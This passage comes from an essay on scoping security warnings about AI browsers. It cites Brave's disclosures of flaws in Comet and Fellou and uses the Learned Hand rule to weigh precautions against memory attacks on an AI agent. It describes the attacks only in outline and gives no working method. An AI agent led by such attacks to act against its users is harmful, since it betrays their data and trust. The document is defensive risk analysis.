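Security researchers could object that careful scoping delays warnings when attackers may already be using the flaw, and that a vivid claim about all AI browsers will reach more people than a paragraph of conditions. Sahib writes in a summary that Brave's work influenced the industry and that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its browser Atlas. If so, the broad warning may have done some good, but Sahib helped issue it, and the account can't show that narrower wording would have achieved less.

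Scoping a conclusion takes little time, because the analyst only has to describe existing evidence. The long delays come from gathering more evidence or waiting for a maker to fix a flaw. For example, Brave published the first Comet flaw 26 days after reporting it, and gave Perplexity notice before publishing.

A well-chosen class can allow an earlier warning. Brave reported the Fellou flaw to Fellou's maker on August 20, 2025 but did not publish it until October 21. A warning in August about every browser with the features in the narrower statement would have covered Fellou's users without giving attackers the details.

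The objection is stronger against analysts who refuse to recommend anything until they have an independent test, because they confuse what to believe with what to do. An analyst who believes a harm is unlikely, or has little idea how likely it is, can still have good reason to recommend an easy precaution.

The American judge Learned Hand set out a rule of this kind in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. He asked whether the burden of adequate precautions was less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. For a precaution that stops a share *e* of attacks, the rule becomes:

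*p* × *L* × *e* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability of a successful attack without the precaution, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost of the precaution.

Suppose a company's staff use an untested agent with memory (the numbers here are invented). Having users check every new memory for six months would cost $10,000 in staff time, and a successful attack would cost $2 million. If the checks stopped every attack, they would be worthwhile if the chance of a successful attack without them over those six months was above 0.5 per cent.

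The company thinks that probabilities of 0.1 per cent and 5 per cent are equally likely, which gives an average of 2.55 per cent and an expected loss of $51,000. Even if the checks stop only half of all attacks, they save $25,500 on average, well over their cost. The company should introduce them, although there is an even chance that the true probability is 0.1 per cent, in which case the money would be largely wasted.

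That decision gives the company no reason to announce that agents with memory are unsafe. The company still believes that an attack has about a 2.55 per cent chance of succeeding within six months, and that this figure is very uncertain. A report to its managers could state the uncertainty and the decision in separate sentences: "We have no test of this agent and don't know how likely an attack is. We recommend checking new memories for six months, because the checks cost far less than the loss we might otherwise expect."

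The same figures don't justify every precaution. If banning the agent cost $300,000 in lost work, that would be about six times the expected loss. The rule is also easy to abuse, because anyone can justify almost any measure by imagining a large enough loss. An analyst should therefore state the probability, the loss and the cost separately, so that others can dispute each one.

A precaution, like the conclusion it is based on, needs a review date. If a test during the six months showed that the true probability was 0.1 per cent, the expected loss would fall to $2,000, and the company should not renew the checks.
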